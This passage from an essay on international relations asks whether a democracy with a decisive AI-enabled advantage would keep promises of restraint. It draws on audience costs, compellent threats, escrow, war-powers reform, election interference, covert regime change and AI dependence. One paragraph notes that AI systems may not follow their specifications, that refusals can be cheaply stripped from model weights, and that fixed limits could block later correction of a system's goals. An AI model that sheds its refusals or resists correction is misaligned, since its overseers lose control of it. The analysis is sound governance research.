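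Leaders also seem reluctant to make commitments that limit their options. Özyurt notes that President George H. W. Bush made explicit threats after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, but both he and Bill Clinton kept American policy toward Bosnia vague. A leader who avoids clear commitments can change course without breaking a promise that voters might punish.

Defenders of the theory can reply that leaders who fear audience costs will avoid empty threats, so historians should rarely see a leader punished for one. This is a reasonable objection to counting punished leaders, but it does not explain why the targets of threats seem to have ignored the mechanism. Snyder and Borghard found that authoritarian governments did not interpret democratic threats in the way the theory expects, and a signal cannot make a threat more credible if the recipient does not understand it.

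The statistical evidence also has a serious flaw. *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (Downes and Sechser 2012) found that the datasets most often used to show a democratic advantage contained few threats of any kind, and few successful democratic ones. A state can enter a military dispute without demanding anything, so the target's failure to respond with force does not show that it gave in. This problem affects Weeks's results as well as Schultz's. Democracies also have fewer disputes over territory, where targets are especially likely to resist, and this alone could make democratic threats look more effective.

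Downes and Sechser therefore examined more than 200 compellent threats, which always include a demand. Threats made by democracies were not significantly more successful than those made by other states. Their study is the most direct test of the claim, and it gives outsiders little reason to believe a democracy more readily than an autocracy.

Democracies may still differ from other states in whom they threaten. *Ballots and Blackmail*, which also uses data on compellent threats, reports that pairs of democracies are significantly less likely than other pairs to try to coerce each other. This extends the dyadic democratic peace from wars to threats. But these data, like counts of wars, omit concessions that a weak state makes before anyone threatens it.

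### Why a dominant state needs to make promises

Fearon's model helps explain how a state can convince a rival that it would go to war despite the heavy losses it would suffer. A state with a decisive advantage would have no difficulty convincing a rival of its willingness to fight, because it would be certain to win and would lose little in doing so.

Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain argues in *Cheap Threats* that drones, contractors and precision weapons have made American threats less effective, because force is now so inexpensive for the United States that threatening it no longer shows determination. Sechser, in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, a review of her book, replies that an adversary has no reason to doubt that a state will do something easy. Chamberlain's evidence comes from only 19 American threats, and when Sechser reclassified three doubtful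 successes, threats had worked about as often after the Cold War as during it. He thinks the United States has trouble coercing weak states because occupying a stubborn country is still expensive. In 2011 the Libyan leader Muammar Gaddafi knew that the United States was unwilling to pay for an occupation, and President Barack Obama publicly ruled out ground troops. If AI made occupation cheap, a leader in Gaddafi's position could no longer rely on that unwillingness.

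The weak state's main difficulty would be deciding whether compliance would protect it. A threat gives the target a reason to comply only if compliance will prevent the punishment. In a version of this argument that Sechser discusses in *Militarized Compellent Threats* (2011), Barry Posen says that giving in to a demand invites further demands. Scholars use the term *assurance* for the accompanying promise not to attack or demand more if the target complies.

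Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), argue that power strengthens threats but weakens assurances. A stronger state is more likely to win a war, so the target can believe it will attack if refused. For the same reason, the target has to expect the stronger state to return with another demand. They tested this in 2018 with 1,028 Americans, who imagined advising the US government in a confrontation with China, which was demanding recognition of its sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands. Japan administers the islands and calls them the Senkakus. The researchers varied which country had military superiority in the region, and whether China had kept an earlier agreement with Vietnam or pressed for further concessions.

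Respondents judged how likely China was to challenge American forces if the United States refused, and how likely it was to do so even if the United States complied. The table shows how each change affected the credibility of China's threat and assurance on five-point scales, after controlling for respondents' characteristics.

| Change in the scenario | Credibility of the threat | Credibility of the assurance |
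|---|---|---|
| China has military superiority | +0.45 | −0.21 |
| China has kept its agreement with Vietnam | No significant effect | +0.35 |

A reputation for restraint also made respondents about 13 per cent less willing to resist. Chinese superiority made them less willing to resist as well, because it strengthened the threat more than it weakened the assurance. But respondents had been unsure whether China would carry out its threat, so superiority could make the threat more credible. If everyone already believes a state's threats, more power mainly weakens its assurances.

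The experiment involved regional superiority over a country that still had a large military, so it is only indirect evidence about a decisive advantage. China also made the demand in every version, so the experiment could not compare regimes. Cebul and his co-authors leave it to future research to determine whether regime type makes assurances more credible.

They conclude that strong states especially need a reputation for restraint, since countries that expect further demands may resist the first one. But a state has this reason to show restraint only while resistance is hard to overcome. A state with a decisive advantage could ignore a country's distrust and take what it wanted.

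Libya shows why a weak government might doubt a democracy's assurances. In 2003 Gaddafi gave up a nuclear weapons programme after repeatedly seeking and receiving assurances that the United States would not press for regime change. In 2011 the United States joined a military intervention that led to his fall. American officials could say that his violent response to an uprising had changed the situation, but this would do little to reassure another leader considering the same bargain.

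There is some evidence that audience costs can support promises of restraint. Cebul and colleagues cite research by Jack Levy and others, who found that leaders lose public support when they promise to stay out of a conflict and then enter it. Patell and Guest, two AI governance researchers, cite a 2025 survey experiment by Makito Takei, who concluded that audience costs can make assurances credible. But voters may object to a broken promise partly because war is dangerous, so they may be more forgiving if the leader wins easily.

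### What it would take for a promise to bind

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They want to prevent a rival from starting a war before the United States gains a decisive advantage. They are not sure that AI could provide one, but a rival might attack merely out of fear that it could.

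In the model, a state that expects to gain a decisive advantage first makes a public promise of restraint. The state may be restrained, with no wish to threaten its rival's survival, or aggressive, in which case it would gain from doing so. The rival cannot tell which. It can start a preventive war, which hurts both sides, or wait and risk an outcome worse than war. If it waits, the leading state gets its advantage and chooses whether to keep the promise.

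Let *V* be what an aggressive state would gain from dominating its rival, and *m* the penalty for breaking the promise. The aggressive state keeps its word only if

*m* ≥ *V*.

If dominance is worth 100 to a state and the penalty for breaking its promise is 30 in lost votes and damaged reputation, the state gains 70 by breaking it. The penalty has to be at least 100 before the promise protects the rival. AI could greatly increase the gains from dominance, which would make it difficult to create a large enough penalty. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. AI could also make the penalty easier to bear. A fine that would be enormous today could be trivial for a country whose economy had grown a hundredfold.

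A sacrifice made in advance would not solve this. Suppose the leading state would lose 20 by destroying some of its weapons and 50 in a preventive war, and that destroying the weapons would persuade the rival not to attack. A restrained state would destroy them, since losing 20 is better than losing 50. An aggressive state has even more reason to do so, because it would avoid the war and later gain 100 from dominance, for a net gain of 80. Since both kinds of state would make the sacrifice, the rival learns nothing from it.

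Making the gesture more costly does not help. The restrained state would abandon it once the cost exceeded the 50 it would lose in a war, whereas the aggressive state would accept a cost of up to 150. Any cost high enough to deter the aggressive state would therefore also deter the restrained one. Patell and Guest find the same problem with costs that a state pays in instalments, such as the upkeep of a monitoring system, if it must pay them whether or not it keeps its promise.

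A penalty for breaking the promise is better because it falls only on a state that breaks its word. Even so, in the basic model, restrained and aggressive states both make the promise. They behave differently only if an aggressive state expects to lose so much by leaving its advantage unused, perhaps because the rival might catch up, that it would rather fight at once. With the numbers above, it would refuse to promise only if that loss were at least 50 and the penalty were at least 150. The rival could then learn from the refusal that the state is aggressive, but it would also be at war.

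A state's intentions may also change after it makes the promise. Voters can replace a government, and leaders may become more ambitious once they have more power. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. Suppose the rival would lose 50 from a preventive war and 500 from being dominated. Even if the rival trusts the present government completely, it does better to attack if it sees more than a 10 per cent chance that the government will become aggressive and break the promise. A penalty for breaking the promise would remove this danger if it were greater than any future government's gain from dominance, but the rival would need to know now how much a future government might want to dominate it.

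Rivals have historical reasons to worry about such changes. Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, took no territory from Austria after defeating it in 1866, and his later diplomacy helped persuade other powers that Germany had limited aims. His successors undid much of this. His case also shows that an undemocratic state can gain a reputation for restraint. Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders in 1994, when Ukraine agreed to give up the nuclear weapons on its territory, but seized Crimea in 2014.

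### Would voters enforce the promise?

Earlier, a leader attacked a weaker state when the gain was greater than *wc* + *n*. A public promise adds the penalty for breaking it, so the leader now attacks only if

gain > *wc* + *n* + *m*.

With a decisive advantage, *c* is close to zero, so the weak state's safety depends on *n*, the leader's reluctance to wrong people who cannot retaliate, and on *m*. The case for a democracy is that its voters could make *m* large.

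Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would want to punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the United States appeared to benefit. The usual explanations for audience costs support their doubt. Voters may dislike an empty threat because it makes the country less credible in the next crisis or makes the leader look incompetent. A country with a decisive advantage would have less need for credibility, and a leader who gained a great deal by breaking a promise might look very competent. Voters could still punish her because they thought breaking the promise was wrong, but outsiders would then depend on voters' moral views for protection.

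Foreign governments could not make up for weak punishment at home. They normally punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate in future, and a dominant state might not need their cooperation. Patell and Guest think a leader who broke a promise would still lose something, because leaders might prefer a prosperous and admired country to one that rules by force. They doubt that this alone would make a promise credible.

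Promises of restraint look more useful when the analysis allows for uncertainty. Suppose that a rival will attack if it sees more than a 10 per cent risk of being dominated. It sees a 30 per cent chance that the United States will gain a decisive advantage, and a 50 per cent chance of being dominated if that happens. The overall risk is 15 per cent, so the rival attacks. If measures to show restraint reduce the second figure to 30 per cent, the overall risk falls to 9 per cent and the rival waits. A rival that expects to catch up eventually would also need the promise to hold for only a limited time.

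This is a good argument that imperfect promises could help prevent a war, but it gives outsiders less reassurance about what happens after someone has won. In the example, the promise is credible enough to keep the rival from attacking, even though the rival still thinks there is a nearly one-in-three chance that a victorious United States would dominate it.

### Proposed remedies

Patell and Guest suggest combining several measures, since no single one is likely to be enough. Diplomacy can give a rival regular evidence about American intentions, and the president can appoint officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty. But a government risks nothing by making private assurances, and an official's record comes from a time when the United States had much less power.

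They would also give Congress more control over the use of force. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents have often ordered limited attacks without its approval. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, a president must report such an attack to Congress within 48 hours and end hostilities within 60 days unless Congress authorises them. Government lawyers have interpreted these limits narrowly. In 2011 they argued that American operations in Libya did not amount to "hostilities", so the 60-day limit did not apply. In 2018 they argued that air strikes on Syria were not a war in the constitutional sense. In 2025 the Trump administration argued that it did not need Congress's approval to attack Iran's nuclear programme.

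A new law could require the president to consult Congress, or get its consent, before using force against another state. That would give opponents a chance to object, and make it more embarrassing for a president to break a promise of restraint. However, Congress would have to word the law carefully to cover an AI-run attack, which might use no soldiers and be over in an afternoon. The War Powers Consultation Act of 2014, which did not pass, would have covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were likely to last, more than a week.

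A president could also act covertly. US law generally requires the president to inform the congressional intelligence committees before a covert operation begins, but as of December 2025 it had several exceptions. In extraordinary circumstances, the president can tell only eight senior members of Congress, or delay notice and explain why later. After 180 days, the president can keep withholding information from the full committees by citing vital national interests. Patell and Guest suggest setting a firm deadline, ending the 180-day exception and informing more committees. These changes would make secret attacks harder to hide from Congress, but they would not give Congress a reason to protect foreigners.

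Another proposal is for the United States to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the *model specifications* of its AI systems, the documents in which developers set out how a system should behave. These would say that the systems should refuse to help plan an attack that threatens another country's survival. If the systems refused reliably, this would restrain even a president whom voters and Congress supported.

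This could fail in several ways. Training does not always make AI systems follow their specifications, and someone with access to a model's internal parameters can cheaply remove its refusals. The government could also keep another system secret. Even a system that refused to design weapons might make scientific discoveries that other people turned into weapons, or help build a successor without the same limits. Rivals would need to check for all of this, and the United States might not let them look closely at its most valuable technology. Permanent limits would create another danger, because developers might later need to correct a system's goals.

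The United States could instead give a third party something valuable to hold, which it would lose if it broke its promise. Patell and Guest suggest AI chips, because the United States could house them in another country and still use them remotely. This arrangement, called *escrow*, does not depend on voters or on damage to the country's reputation. In the earlier example, chips worth 100 would be enough to remove the gain from dominance.

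But a stake that large might be politically impossible, and a smaller one would not deter an aggressive government. The parties would also have to agree on when the United States could take its property back. If the date were fixed, an aggressive government could wait for it and then attack. Leaving the chips abroad indefinitely would avoid this, but a state with a decisive advantage might be able to recover them by force. The host country could threaten to destroy them at the first sign of an attack, but it would have to act before the dominant state could stop it.

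Patell and Guest also describe weapons that can fire only in response to an attack, and systems that would automatically disable important American assets, such as military data centres, after a first strike. Both would need reliable ways to detect who attacked first, and either side might try to fool these systems. The dominant state could also build other weapons without these limits. Patell and Guest consider these mechanisms speculative and think the United States would be very unlikely to accept them today.

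### Which remedies need a democracy?

War-powers reform is the remedy that depends most on democracy. It requires a legislature that can refuse the executive, and probably courts or voters who will support the legislature when the executive ignores it. A dictator could create an assembly with the same formal powers, but few people would expect it to use them against him.

A ruling party with a collective leadership could make its promise of restraint more credible by requiring its senior members to approve any attack. Weeks's research suggests that senior members can hold a leader to account, and that foreigners can often see whether a leader shares power. Foreigners would find it much harder to see whether the leadership had followed the approval rule before a secret operation. A leader who later gained control of appointments and the security services could also abolish the rule.

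Democracies and autocracies can both adopt model specifications, escrow and technical limits on weapons. An autocrat might even find them easier to adopt, because he would not have to persuade a legislature to put national assets in foreign hands. A democracy's advantage is that cheating would be harder to hide, because journalists, opposition politicians or officials who leak information might reveal a secret data centre or an AI system without the promised limits. Potter and Baum argue in *In democracies an effective media and opposition are both needed to sanction* that voters need both the media and an opposition to punish leaders' mistakes in foreign policy. Strict military secrecy would weaken this advantage. The United States, for example, can give only a few members of Congress full information about its most sensitive weapons programmes.

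Democracy also affects how often a government's intentions change. In 2018 Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear agreement that Obama's administration had reached with Iran and other powers three years earlier. If each election carried a 5 per cent chance of bringing in a government willing to break a promise of restraint, the chance of at least one such government in five elections would be about 23 per cent. An autocrat might stay in office for all that time and keep his word, but he could also change his mind, and fewer people could stop him.

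A legislature with a real veto could stop an elected leader from breaking a promise of restraint, which is an advantage over one-person rule. But its members, like the leader, answer only to their own country's voters. They would protect outsiders if enough of them thought breaking the promise was wrong or too risky, but they could also vote to break it.

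## Control without conquest

A dominant state could keep a promise not to attack and still control other countries. It could pay their leaders, help its friends win their elections or cut off their trade, and none of this would appear in data on wars. *Partisan electoral interventions by the great powers* (Levin 2016) gives an idea of how much such data leave out. It counts 117 times that the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) interfered in foreign elections between 1946 and 2000. Earlier datasets cited in the paper record 53 sizeable military interventions and 18 imposed changes of government by the same two countries in that period.

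| Method | What the dominant state does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Buying policy | Gives a government aid in return for a policy it would not otherwise choose | American aid to Egypt after its 1979 peace treaty with Israel |
| Election interference | Helps or harms one side in another country's election | Soviet and American help for opposing sides in Italy in 1948 |
| Covert overthrow | Secretly helps to remove a foreign government | The American and British operation in Iran in 1953 |
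| Imposing a government by force | Openly uses its own military to install new leaders | The Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956 |
| Economic coercion | Cuts off trade, money or technology, or threatens to | China's restrictions on Australian barley, wine and coal from 2020 |

### Buying policy from a dictator

*Foreign Aid and Policy Concessions* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2007) treats aid as a purchase. The donor's leader wants a concession, such as a military base, and the recipient's leader wants money to keep supporters loyal.

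A simplified example shows who buys from whom. Suppose a base benefits each citizen of the donor state by 0.1, while hosting it harms each citizen of the recipient state by 0.5. The donor government's supporters would otherwise share the aid money, and the recipient government's supporters share whatever aid arrives.

| | Leader with 10 supporters | Leader with 1,000 supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Most that a donor would pay | 1 | 100 |
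| Least that a recipient would accept | 5 | 500 |

The only possible deal is between a democratic donor, who will pay up to 100, and a dictator, who will accept as little as 5. If they agree on 20, each of the donor's supporters gives up 0.02 for a policy worth 0.1. Each of the dictator's ten supporters receives 2 and loses 0.5. Everyone else in the recipient state loses 0.5 and gets nothing. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith suggest that many people in poor countries hate the United States and also want to live there because its government provides good policies for its residents, partly by paying foreign rulers for policies that harm their own people.

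If the recipient became a democracy, its price would rise from 5 to 500 and the donor would lose the base. So an elected leader who wants to keep the base has a reason to want the dictator to stay in power.

*A Political Economy of Aid* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith 2009) tested the theory on aid given between 1960 and 2001 by OECD members, most of them rich democracies. Poor states with small coalitions were the most likely to receive aid, but among the recipients, those with larger coalitions and higher incomes received more. A charitable donor would also help poor countries, but we would not expect it to give more to the richer recipients. The pattern makes sense if concessions from recipients with larger coalitions and higher incomes are more expensive, and the study found little sign of humanitarian motives.

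Since few of the donors were autocracies, this is better evidence about whom democracies buy from than about whether autocracies buy less. Autocracies do sometimes pay for influence, as the Soviet Union did when it subsidised Cuba for about three decades. Researchers also disagree about how aid affects dictators. *Aid Is Not Oil* (2016) challenges research that likens aid to oil revenue, which a ruler can spend on whatever keeps him in power. Donors can attach conditions to aid or give it in a form that is hard to divert, so aid does not necessarily make a dictator more secure.

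Amodei's offer to share AI's benefits is a trade of this kind. But a dictator who relies on repression would want far more in return for ending it, as Amodei would require, than for hosting a military base. A dominant democracy would have to offer the least for concessions that don't threaten the dictator's power at home.

If AI made the donor so rich that 500 was trivial, the donor could afford to buy concessions from democracies too, and would have less reason to prefer dictators. But a state with a decisive advantage might not need to pay anybody. It could threaten the recipient instead, and the recipient's leader would make the same concession without payment.

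### Interfering in elections

A government that cannot buy a policy from a democracy can try to change who governs that democracy. Levin counts an act as election interference only if a state intends to help or harm one side and gives up or risks something significant, such as money for a campaign or its credibility if a public threat fails, so a photograph with a favoured candidate doesn't count. The methods he records include smuggling frozen meat into Chile during a shortage before the 1964 election and drugging a candidate in the Philippines just before a major press conference in 1953. He also records the Soviet Union giving up a military base in Finland in 1956.

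The United States carried out 81 of the 117 interventions, and the Soviet Union or Russia carried out the other 36. Together they interfered in about one in nine of the world's competitive national elections, and nearly two-thirds of the interventions were secret. *Introducing PEIG 2.0* (Levin, 2025) extended the data to 2014 and added newly found cases from earlier years, which raised the total by 37 per cent.

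These figures don't show that democracies interfere more than autocracies. The United States was much richer than the Soviet Union, and the Soviet Union had little reason to interfere in elections in eastern Europe, where the governments it had installed did not allow competitive ones. Much of the American record also comes from congressional investigations and declassified files, while the Soviet record relies heavily on notes that a KGB archivist, Vasili Mitrokhin, smuggled to the West. Levin left out Britain, France and China because he could not get comparable information about their secret operations.

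He did find that, among countries that held competitive elections, the more democratic ones were no less likely to be targets. In 64 per cent of the interventions, the target had a Polity score of at least 6, and in 38 per cent it had the maximum score of 10.

The two powers probably did not usually interfere in elections because the other side was doing so, although officials often give that reason. Levin found only seven elections in which the two backed opposing sides, even though he looked specifically for a second intervention whenever he found a first. Both powers also continued to interfere after the Cold War. A dominant state might therefore not stop interfering just because it had no rival.

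On average, interference raised the favoured side's share of the vote by about 3 percentage points. *When the Great Power Gets a Vote*, which analyses the same elections, found that open help worked better than secret help. A 3-point shift from the winner to the loser would have changed the result in 7 of the 14 American presidential elections from 1960 to 2012. Many individual attempts could still have failed, though. Lockhart's *How Effective Are Covert Operations?* concludes that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) did not decide Chile's elections between 1964 and 1973, and that shifting alliances among Chilean parties explain the results better.

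Voters in the interfering country are unlikely to object. HKU Bulletin's *When Foreign Governments Meddle in Elections*, an account of Levin's research, cites surveys showing that citizens of countries such as the United States have no problem with their own government interfering abroad, even if other states have interfered in their elections. So *n* seems small for this kind of control. Voters who would oppose an unprovoked invasion of a fellow democracy might not mind their government helping to choose that country's prime minister.

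### Covert overthrow

In *Covert Regime Change*, O'Rourke (2018) used declassified documents to list US attempts to change foreign governments between 1947 and 1989. She found 64 covert attempts and 6 open ones. Sixteen of the covert attempts aimed to influence elections, so her count overlaps with Levin's. The others included plots to assassinate leaders, support for military coups and weapons for rebels.

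The side the United States supported took power in 25 of the 64 covert operations and 4 of the 6 open ones. Backing a coup succeeded 9 times out of 13, but arming dissidents succeeded only 4 times out of 35, largely because the dissidents were weak. O'Rourke argues that officials accepted the lower success rate of covert action because they thought they could deny involvement. Denial reduces the risk of retaliation and lets a government act against values it professes in public.

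In her account, American leaders intervened openly only when they expected a quick, decisive victory. A state with a decisive advantage could expect such a victory almost everywhere and would not have to fear retaliation, so its main remaining reason for secrecy would be to avoid disapproval. It might therefore act openly against governments its voters disliked and secretly against those its voters would want to leave alone.

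Being a democracy gave a foreign government little protection from covert operations. Eighteen of the 64 operations, or 28 per cent, took place in democracies, which made up 34 per cent of O'Rourke's comparison group. That gap is small enough to be due to chance. She also found that covert operations were most likely to succeed against weak states, democracies and American allies.

The United States supported authoritarian forces in 44 of the covert operations, and at least six of these aimed to replace a liberal democracy with a dictatorship. It tried to turn a dictatorship into a democracy in 8 of the covert operations and 3 of the open ones. This fits selectorate theory's prediction that democracies will install compliant dictators better than it fits the view that they spread their own institutions. But O'Rourke thinks officials chose pragmatically, supporting democracy when they believed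 most people in the country shared American interests and otherwise supporting whoever did. If she is right, a country's chance of governing itself under a dominant democracy would depend on how far its people already shared that democracy's interests.

Chile had held competitive elections for decades when the socialist Salvador Allende won the presidency in 1970. The United States tried to keep him from taking office and then worked to undermine his government, which the Chilean military overthrew in 1973. *Overt Peace, Covert War?* (Downes and Lilley 2010) used this case to test three explanations of the democratic peace. American conduct was highly inconsistent with the explanations based on norms and on checks and balances, and more consistent with selectorate theory. Yet the operations were unlikely to succeed and likely to become public if they failed, a combination that a cautious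 democratic leader should avoid.

*Democracy, Foreign Forces, and War* sets out some of the replies from defenders of the democratic peace, who argue that the targets of American covert action were generally not stable, long-standing democracies and that covert action falls short of war. *Covert Operations, Wars, Detainee Destinations, and the Psychology of Democratic Peace* goes further and treats the secrecy as support for the theory. It argues that leaders who want to harm another democracy do so covertly because the public would see an open attack as illegitimate. That is a reasonable defence of a finding about wars, but it still leaves a democratic government exposed to a coup that the attacker's voters never hear about, even if those voters protect it from invasion.

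Covert operations can also be disastrous for the population. In O'Rourke's data, the chance of a civil war over ten years was about 40 per cent for countries that the United States had targeted and about 20 per cent for those it had left alone. The chance that the government would kill at least 1,000 civilians in a sustained campaign was 55 per cent for targeted countries and 17 per cent for the others. Part of the difference is because some of the targeted countries were already unstable. When O'Rourke compared them with similar countries, failed operations were still followed by significantly more civil wars and mass killings, but successful ones were not. A state with a decisive advantage would presumably fail less often, so it might do less of this damage per attempt, but it might also make many more attempts.

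No one has compiled an equally complete list of Soviet or Chinese covert operations. O'Rourke's figures cover only what a powerful democracy did, so we can't tell from them whether an autocracy with the same opportunities would have done more.

### What imposed governments become

Research on regime change by force allows a direct comparison between democratic and autocratic interveners. *Forced to Be Free?* (Downes and Monten, 2013) examines 70 cases in the twentieth century in which one state removed another's leader but left the country formally independent. On average, these countries became no more democratic than similar countries that had not had a leader removed this way. A summary of the study, *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy*, adds that interventions by democracies were no more likely to lead to democratic improvement than interventions by autocracies,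 and that the United States did no better than other democracies.

Bueno de Mesquita and George Downs argued in 2006 that democratic interveners prefer friendly dictators to elected governments. Peceny (2014), reviewing the study in *Article Review 26*, notes that its data partly contradict this argument. Some democracies tried to build democratic institutions where they intervened, for example by sponsoring elections. These efforts succeeded mostly where conditions were already favourable, as in West Germany and Japan after 1945, which had industrial economies, fairly homogeneous populations and some earlier experience of representative government.

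Peceny thinks the result could change with a broader set of cases. The study leaves out peace settlements such as the one that ended the Bosnian war in 1995, and American pressure on allied dictators to liberalise. Including these might make democratic interveners look better, while including failed attempts at regime change might make them look worse.

Interveners' motives vary, so a dominant democracy would not always prefer dictators. But the obstacles that Downes and Monten identify are inside the target country, and greater military power would not remove them. Downes and Monten also point out that weak, poor states are the easiest to overthrow and the least likely to become democracies afterwards. A state with a decisive advantage could easily overthrow any other, including rich ones where a democracy might last, though many of those are already democracies.

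New governments often disappoint the state that installed them. In *Catastrophic Success*, Downes (2023) examined two centuries of imposed regime change and found that it did not make conflict between the intervener and the target less likely. A new leader faces the same geography and public opinion as the old one, and has to satisfy people at home. In O'Rourke's study, about half of the governments that took office with covert American help later lost power violently. Installed leaders served American interests for long only if they still depended heavily on American aid. A dominant state that wants lasting obedience therefore has reason to keep other governments dependent on it, whether or not it chose their leaders.

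### Sanctions and control of networks

Democracies appear to use economic pressure more often than autocracies do. Lektzian and Souva (2003), in *The economic peace between democracies*, argue that democratic governments can face pressure to impose sanctions from more interest groups than other governments do. They also expect democratic leaders to choose sanctions that are likely to work and do little harm at home. In line with these predictions, they found in a standard dataset that democracies imposed sanctions more often than other regimes, preferred to target non-democracies, and were more likely to use financial sanctions and to pursue minor goals.

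This is some of the best evidence that regime type affects how a state coerces others, but it also suggests why the restraint might not last. If democratic leaders choose their sanctions carefully because trade restrictions hurt their own public, they could impose much harsher ones if their economy needed nothing from abroad. The preference for sparing democracies also depends partly on expecting them to resist effectively, and a state with overwhelming economic power would no longer expect that of anyone.

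Central positions in global networks already give some states this kind of power. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's 2019 article "Weaponized Interdependence" explains that many networks have a few hubs through which most traffic passes, and that a state with authority over a hub can watch what others are doing or cut them off. Banks, for example, send payment instructions through SWIFT, a messaging system based in Belgium. After the September 11 attacks, the US Treasury used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist finance. In 2012, under European and American pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks, which made it much harder for Iran to sell oil.

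Farrell and Newman add that a government needs suitable laws and agencies to exploit a hub, so domestic institutions can limit what it does with one. In principle, a democracy with strong courts and privacy laws should therefore be more restrained. But such laws often protect a state's own citizens much better than they protect foreigners, and democracies were responsible for both uses of SWIFT.

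China has more often used access to its market as leverage. In a 2018 study for the Center for a New American Security, Peter Harrell, Elizabeth Rosenberg and Edoardo Saravalle found that it usually relied on informal measures it could deny, such as customs delays, safety inspections and limits on tourism. After the South Korean company Lotte provided land for an American missile defence system, Chinese officials closed dozens of its stores in China in 2017, citing fire safety. When Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of COVID-19 in 2020, China imposed duties on Australian barley and wine, calling them a response to unfair pricing, and stopped buying most Australian coal.

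American sanctions usually have a published legal basis, and the companies they affect can sometimes challenge them in court. That makes them easier to predict than an unexplained customs delay. But the United States was just as keen on deniability when it overthrew governments, so the contrast is not between an open democracy and a secretive autocracy. Counts of sanctions may miss measures that China never admits to, which can make it look milder than it is.

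Australia did not back down, and its exporters sold much of their barley and coal elsewhere. A country can do that only while it has other customers, and a state with complete economic superiority might be the only one worth trading with.

### Dependence on another state's AI

AI could become the most important network of this kind. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) defines sovereignty as the extent to which a nation independently controls its AI technologies, and proposes measuring it partly by the share of the nation's AI computing power that comes from domestic sources. A country that supplies 20 of the 100 units of computing power it uses would score 0.2, and could lose the other 80 if foreign suppliers cut it off. The paper compares this to air power, where a country that flies imported jets from borrowed airfields depends on its suppliers and hosts.

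The model is a diagram of causes and effects that has not yet been turned into a simulation or tested against data. It shows how a state can increase its own AI capacity or reduce a rival's by acting on chips, electricity, water, data or skilled workers. It is the same for both sides and includes no measure of regime type. This is a fair starting assumption because a chip shortage does the same damage whoever causes it.

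Dependence on AI may give a supplier more control than aid does. A leader who has received money or weapons can keep using them after a quarrel with the donor. If a country's hospitals, tax office and army run on AI in another state's data centres, the supplier could switch the AI off within minutes, or degrade it and blame a fault. The supplier might also be able to read what foreign officials ask the AI. Farrell and Newman describe these two powers, cutting off access and surveillance, and here a supplier would hold them over a service that a country might need for almost everything.

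This could make client governments as obedient as the most aid-dependent leaders in O'Rourke's study. It would also change the price of a concession in the aid model. A dictator whose police force runs on foreign AI has less need to pay local supporters, but he cannot risk offending the supplier. His people would then have even less influence over him than they do under an ordinary dictatorship.

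A democratic supplier might be slower to use this power, because private companies may own the AI and want to keep their customers, and courts can review a government's order to cut those customers off. But other democracies cannot assume they will get equal access. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped exports of advanced AI chips to most countries, including democracies such as Switzerland and India. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May.

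Countries can reduce their dependence by running downloaded models on their own computers or by buying from several suppliers. But they would still need chips, and a model they could run themselves might be far less capable than the dominant state's. Using several suppliers would not help if one state controlled them all.

### How much control, and what kind

In 1966 Charles de Gaulle withdrew France from NATO's integrated military command and told American troops to leave the country, which they did. Ten years earlier, Hungary's government announced that it was leaving the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet alliance, and Soviet troops overthrew that government within days. The United States seems to have demanded less control over its allies than the Soviet Union did, and this is probably the best argument from the Cold War for preferring a democratic winner.

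But France was a large, rich country with its own nuclear weapons. Guatemala is a closer match for Hungary, as a weak state near a great power. In 1954 the CIA organised the overthrow of Guatemala's elected president, Jacobo Arbenz, whom American officials saw as sympathetic to communism. The United States used a small exile force, propaganda and pressure on the Guatemalan army, whereas the Soviet Union used tanks in Hungary. In both cases, the nearby power removed a government it would not accept. Every country would be as weak relative to a state with a decisive AI advantage as Guatemala was relative to the United States.

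The evidence is therefore better on the form of control than on the amount. Democracies are more likely to impose sanctions, they buy policies from dictators, and the United States nearly always preferred covert regime change to open force. These studies do not show that democracies settle for less influence over weak states than autocracies do, and the records of autocracies are too incomplete to show that democracies want more.

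The form of control still matters to the people subject to it. A government that loses aid or faces sanctions can refuse to comply and accept the consequences, and its citizens are less likely to die than in an invasion. Governments could refuse largely because they had other sources of money, trade and protection. If one state supplied the AI that all the others needed, a threat to withdraw it could be as hard to resist as an army.

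## States that have held overwhelming superiority

No modern state has had a decisive advantage over all the others, but several have been far stronger than most of the countries they dealt with. The table compares four of them.

| State and period | What it could have taken | What it took | What held it back | Did its regime matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, about 1815 to 1890 | Almost any port, island or fleet outside the great powers | A growing empire and one-sided treaties | Cost, and armies on the European continent that it could not match | Parliament debated wars on weak states but seldom stopped them |
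| United States, 1945 to 1949 | Perhaps Soviet concessions, at the risk of losing western Europe | Bases and Pacific islands | Few bombs, the Soviet army and moral objections | Probably, by making a surprise attack hard to justify |
| Soviet Union in eastern Europe, 1945 to 1989 | Nearly everything there | Land, reparations and control of governments | Local resistance in a few countries, and American power further west | Probably, in how it ruled |
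| United States after 1991 | Control of most small states | Very little land, but it overthrew several governments | The cost of occupation, and other states' nuclear weapons | Unclear |

### The only atomic bombs

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. It did not use them to dominate the world. How strongly this supports trusting a democracy with an unbeatable weapon depends on what the United States could have done with them.

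Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* puts the American stockpile at 6 bombs in 1945, 11 in 1946, 32 in 1947, 110 in 1948 and 235 in 1949. Most of them were not ready for use. In the spring of 1947 the United States probably had parts for only about seven complete bombs, none of them assembled, and *The Sandia Pioneers* (American Diplomacy, 2002) reports that the armed forces had no teams to assemble them.

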